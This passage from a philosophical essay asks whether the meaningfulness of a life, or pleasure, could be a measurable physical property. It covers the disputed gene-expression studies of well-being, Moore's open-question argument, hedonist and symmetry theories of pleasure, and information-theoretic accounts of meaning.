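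Fredrickson and colleagues then measured the activity of 53 genes in the participants' white blood cells. Under long-term stress, genes that promote inflammation tend to become more active, and some genes that fight viruses less active. They reported that people with more hedonic well-being showed more of this stress pattern, while people with more eudaimonic well-being showed less of it. The two scores correlated at about 0.8, so pleasure and purpose seemed much easier to tell apart by gene activity than by people's answers.

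In 2014 Nicholas Brown and colleagues reanalysed the data. There are 8,191 ways to split fourteen questions into two groups, and they ran the gene analysis on every one. In 69.2% of the splits, both groups had a statistically significant link to the genes. If the method worked properly, chance alone should produce this about 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). They also replaced people's answers with random numbers and still found many significant effects.

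A likely reason is that the original method estimated an effect for each gene and then treated the 53 estimates as independent. Genes rise and fall together, so the estimates are correlated. If their average correlation is ρ, the true uncertainty in their mean is √(1 + 52ρ) times what the method assumes. Even if ρ is 0.1, this is about 2.5 times, and a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 43% of the time.

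Cole and Fredrickson replied that the reanalysis itself contained errors. In 2015 they and their colleagues published results from 122 new participants, using a statistical model that allowed for correlated genes. Eudaimonic well-being was again associated with less of the stress pattern. Hedonic well-being had no consistent link to it, so the part of the original claim that associated pleasure without purpose with a worse pattern did not replicate.

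Brown and colleagues replied in 2016 that the different models gave contradictory results and that a result could depend on a single participant. That year, the biologist Jeffrey Walker found in simulations that the newer model also gave far too many false positives. With simpler methods, the effects in the data were very small compared with their uncertainty. Cole and others have since reported links between eudaimonic well-being and these genes in further groups, so the question remains open, but the existing evidence is weak. A convincing test would need a separate laboratory to commit to its analysis before seeing the data.

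The well-being scores come from people's own answers, so even a reliable link would be a correlation with *felt* meaning. The biochemist and her double would have given the same answers, and their blood could have been the same too.

### Looking beyond the brain

If a subjective theory is right, meaningfulness could be a brain state. Taylor's Sisyphus needs only to be fulfilled, and fulfilment may be a state of his brain. On objective and hybrid theories, no brain state could be enough, because the biochemist and her double have the same brain states but different achievements. Similarly, a banknote and a perfect forgery can match atom for atom and differ only in origin. And if the double's treatment starts saving children only after she dies, she has no brain states at all when her work succeeds.

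The meaning of her life could still be a wider physical relation that runs from her laboratory through factories and hospitals to her patients' cells. On Stevenson's theory that meaning is net benefit to others, it would also depend on how the patients would have fared without her. Nobody can observe that, but doctors can estimate it. If 60 of 1,000 treated children die in a trial, compared with 100 of 1,000 untreated ones, the treatment saves about 40 in every 1,000, or about 2,000 if 50,000 children receive it.

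We learn much more about what she contributed from this than we would from a brain scan. But the trial measures survival. We can treat the 2,000 lives as a measure of meaning only if we assume that a life gets its meaning from benefiting others, which no trial of the drug could test.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued against treating such an assumption as a definition. We can agree that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", this would be like asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same as pleasantness, and thought the argument would work against any other natural property.

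The argument applies equally well to meaningfulness. Someone can agree that the double's work saved 2,000 children and still ask whether her life was meaningful. Wolf might ask this if the double had hated every day in the laboratory.

Naturalists, who think that value is part of the natural world, reply that Moore's test only compares the meanings of words. Two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was H₂O all along. The question about the double might likewise be open only because nobody has finished the investigation.

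The reply shows that Moore's argument doesn't rule out identity, but it doesn't show how anyone could discover the identity. Chemists had samples of water to study, and its composition explained why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Philosophers can start from lives that almost everyone calls meaningful, such as Nelson Mandela's. But a physical property shared by those lives would need to explain something. The obvious thing to explain is why people admire those lives, and that depends on what the admirers believe about them.

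The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another difficulty in the early 1990s. If people on a distant planet used "water" for a different liquid, we would say that their word meant something else. But if they used "good" to guide their choices as we do, and a different natural property explained their use of it, we would probably say that they disagreed with us about what is good. If so, "good" doesn't simply refer to whichever natural property explains our use of it.

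This objection may be weaker for "meaningful". Calhoun noticed that theorists of meaning constantly accuse one another of talking about something else, which is also what we would say about the people with the different liquid. If the planet's inhabitants called only famous lives meaningful, some of us would say they were wrong about meaning, and others would say they meant fame. A naturalist could use this to argue that the word has several referents, each perhaps natural, but then meaningfulness would not be a single physical property.

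### Whether pleasure is easier to find

Hedonists seem to have an advantage here, since pleasure is an experience and doesn't depend on events elsewhere. Rawlette also argues that we can observe value itself. She imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience, including colours, sounds and smells. The scientist finds two qualities that can be described accurately only as "good" and "bad". On her view, being intrinsically good just means having the first quality. She also cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated very different pleasures and displeasures on one scale and then mostly chose whatever gave the highest total. If she is right, we could work out how good an outcome is by finding out how much pleasure and pain it contains.

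Rawlette answers Moore by distinguishing several senses of "good". The philosopher Allan Gibbard had pointed out that "not all that is pleasant is good" makes sense, which it shouldn't if "pleasant" and "good" mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that it makes sense because some pleasures have bad effects. Her view does imply that calling pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way makes no sense, and she thinks this is correct.

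Pluralists can agree about that sentence. A harder test for Rawlette is the claim that knowledge is intrinsically good even when nobody enjoys it. On her definition, this should be as confused as saying that a bachelor is married. The claim may be false, but the many philosophers who have defended it don't seem to misunderstand the words. One could reply that even careful speakers can miss a definition, but then whether a sentence sounds coherent is poor evidence about definitions, including hers.

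Hedonists also have trouble combining the claim that pleasure is physical with the claim that its value is intrinsic. In *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, Broi (2026) argues that if pleasure reduces to a physical state, or to a functional state (one defined by its causes and effects), that state is probably motivational by nature, since it makes the creature want the pleasure to continue. If nothing else about the state explains its value, its value comes from the creature's wanting it. The value then depends on an attitude, as a friend's value to you depends partly on your trust and affection, so it isn't intrinsic to the pleasure.

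Hedonists can avoid this conclusion by denying that the feeling of pleasure reduces to anything physical. Brain states would then only correlate with pleasure, whose value would be intrinsic but probably not part of the natural world. Broi thinks this might be their best option. But they would lose much of their advantage, because scientists measuring the brain would no longer be measuring pleasure itself.

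The step in Broi's argument most open to doubt is the claim that pleasure is motivational by its nature. Berridge's rats stopped seeking food when they had almost no dopamine, yet they still licked their lips at sugar. This looks like pleasure without the usual motivation. A defender can answer that the argument requires only a disposition to want the pleasure to continue, which might remain even when a damaged brain can't act on it. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out measuring pleasure, since the strength of a want may be as physical as anything else in the brain.

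### Pleasure as symmetry

Most scientists who study pleasure look for the brain regions and chemicals that produce it in animals. The Qualia Research Institute, a small American non-profit, has looked for a structure that any pleasant experience would have, in any kind of mind. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), its co-founder Michael Edward Johnson proposed that a mathematical object could represent every feature of an experience, and that the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant the experience is. His colleague Andrés Gómez Emilsson suggested a way to test this on brains. The test treats a brain's activity as a mixture of standing waves and scores how well their frequencies harmonise, like notes in a chord. If the idea is right, higher scores should go with more pleasure.

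If this were true, a designer could tell whether hedonium was working without relying on its reports. But the theory doesn't yet specify a quantity to measure. A square has eight symmetries, counting rotations, reflections and leaving it as it is, while a longer rectangle has four. If pleasure rose in proportion to the number of symmetries, stretching a square by a millionth of its width would halve the pleasure. Counting near-symmetries avoids this but requires a threshold for what counts as near, and different thresholds could rank the same two experiences differently.

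Brain activity is unusually synchronised during many epileptic seizures, yet only a few patients report bliss or ecstasy. Defenders can reply that the symmetry belongs to the experience, not to the brain tissue. But nobody knows how to derive the mathematical object from a brain, so almost any failed prediction could be blamed on the derivation. Scanning people while they rate their pleasure could establish only a correlation. Extending the result to a crystal or a computer chip requires the further claim that symmetry *is* pleasure, or at least produces it in anything conscious.

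### Happiness without surroundings

Theories like this one assume that a small pattern could be happy by itself. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong questioned this in a 2015 essay, *Hedonium's semantic problem*. He started from the idea that manipulating symbols isn't enough to give them meaning. Setting a variable called "happy" to 1 doesn't make a program happy, and the program would run the same way if the variable were called "hungry". An animal's state may count as happiness because of its connections to the rest of the animal and its world, such as what causes the state and what the animal does next. Armstrong doubted that a tiny pattern, copied endlessly without those connections, would still be happy.

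A hedonist can point out that people can feel joy in dreams, when they have almost no contact with the world. This suggests that happiness can survive for a while without its surroundings. But the dreamer still has a whole brain, with memories and habits that the world shaped over many years, so the example doesn't suggest that something far simpler than a brain could be happy.

If the simplest thing that can feel pleasure has to be nearly as complex as a brain, hedonium is still possible, but each mind in it needs more resources just to exist. In the earlier formula, those resources are the fixed amount F and the best intensity is √F, so if F were a hundred times larger, the best intensity would be ten times higher. A maximiser would then build fewer minds, each with much more intense pleasure.

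Armstrong's doubt concerns meaning in the sense that smoke means fire. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a physical measure of this kind of meaning in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They count information as meaningful to a system if the system needs it to continue existing. To measure it, they scramble the link between the system and its surroundings, while leaving each as it was, and calculate how well the system then maintains itself. They use entropy for this calculation because a living animal stays within a narrow range of physical states, while a dead one decays into many.

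Suppose a mouse remembers which of four equally likely burrows contains food, and whether the stone by its nest is black or white. The first memory carries 2 bits of information and the second carries 1. The mouse could starve if its memory of the food were scrambled, but scrambling its memory of the stone would make no difference to it. So in this simplified case, 2 of its 3 bits are meaningful.

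An isolated unit of hedonium that uses no information about its surroundings would score zero. That score makes Armstrong's contrast more precise, but it doesn't prove that the unit feels nothing, because pleasure may not have to be about anything.

The measure also has little to do with whether a life is meaningful. A tapeworm needs information about its host to survive, so it has some meaning in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. A soldier who sees where a grenade has landed and throws herself on it to save her comrades uses that information in a way that kills her. By their measure, the information has negative value to her, although her comrades may think this was the most meaningful thing she ever did.
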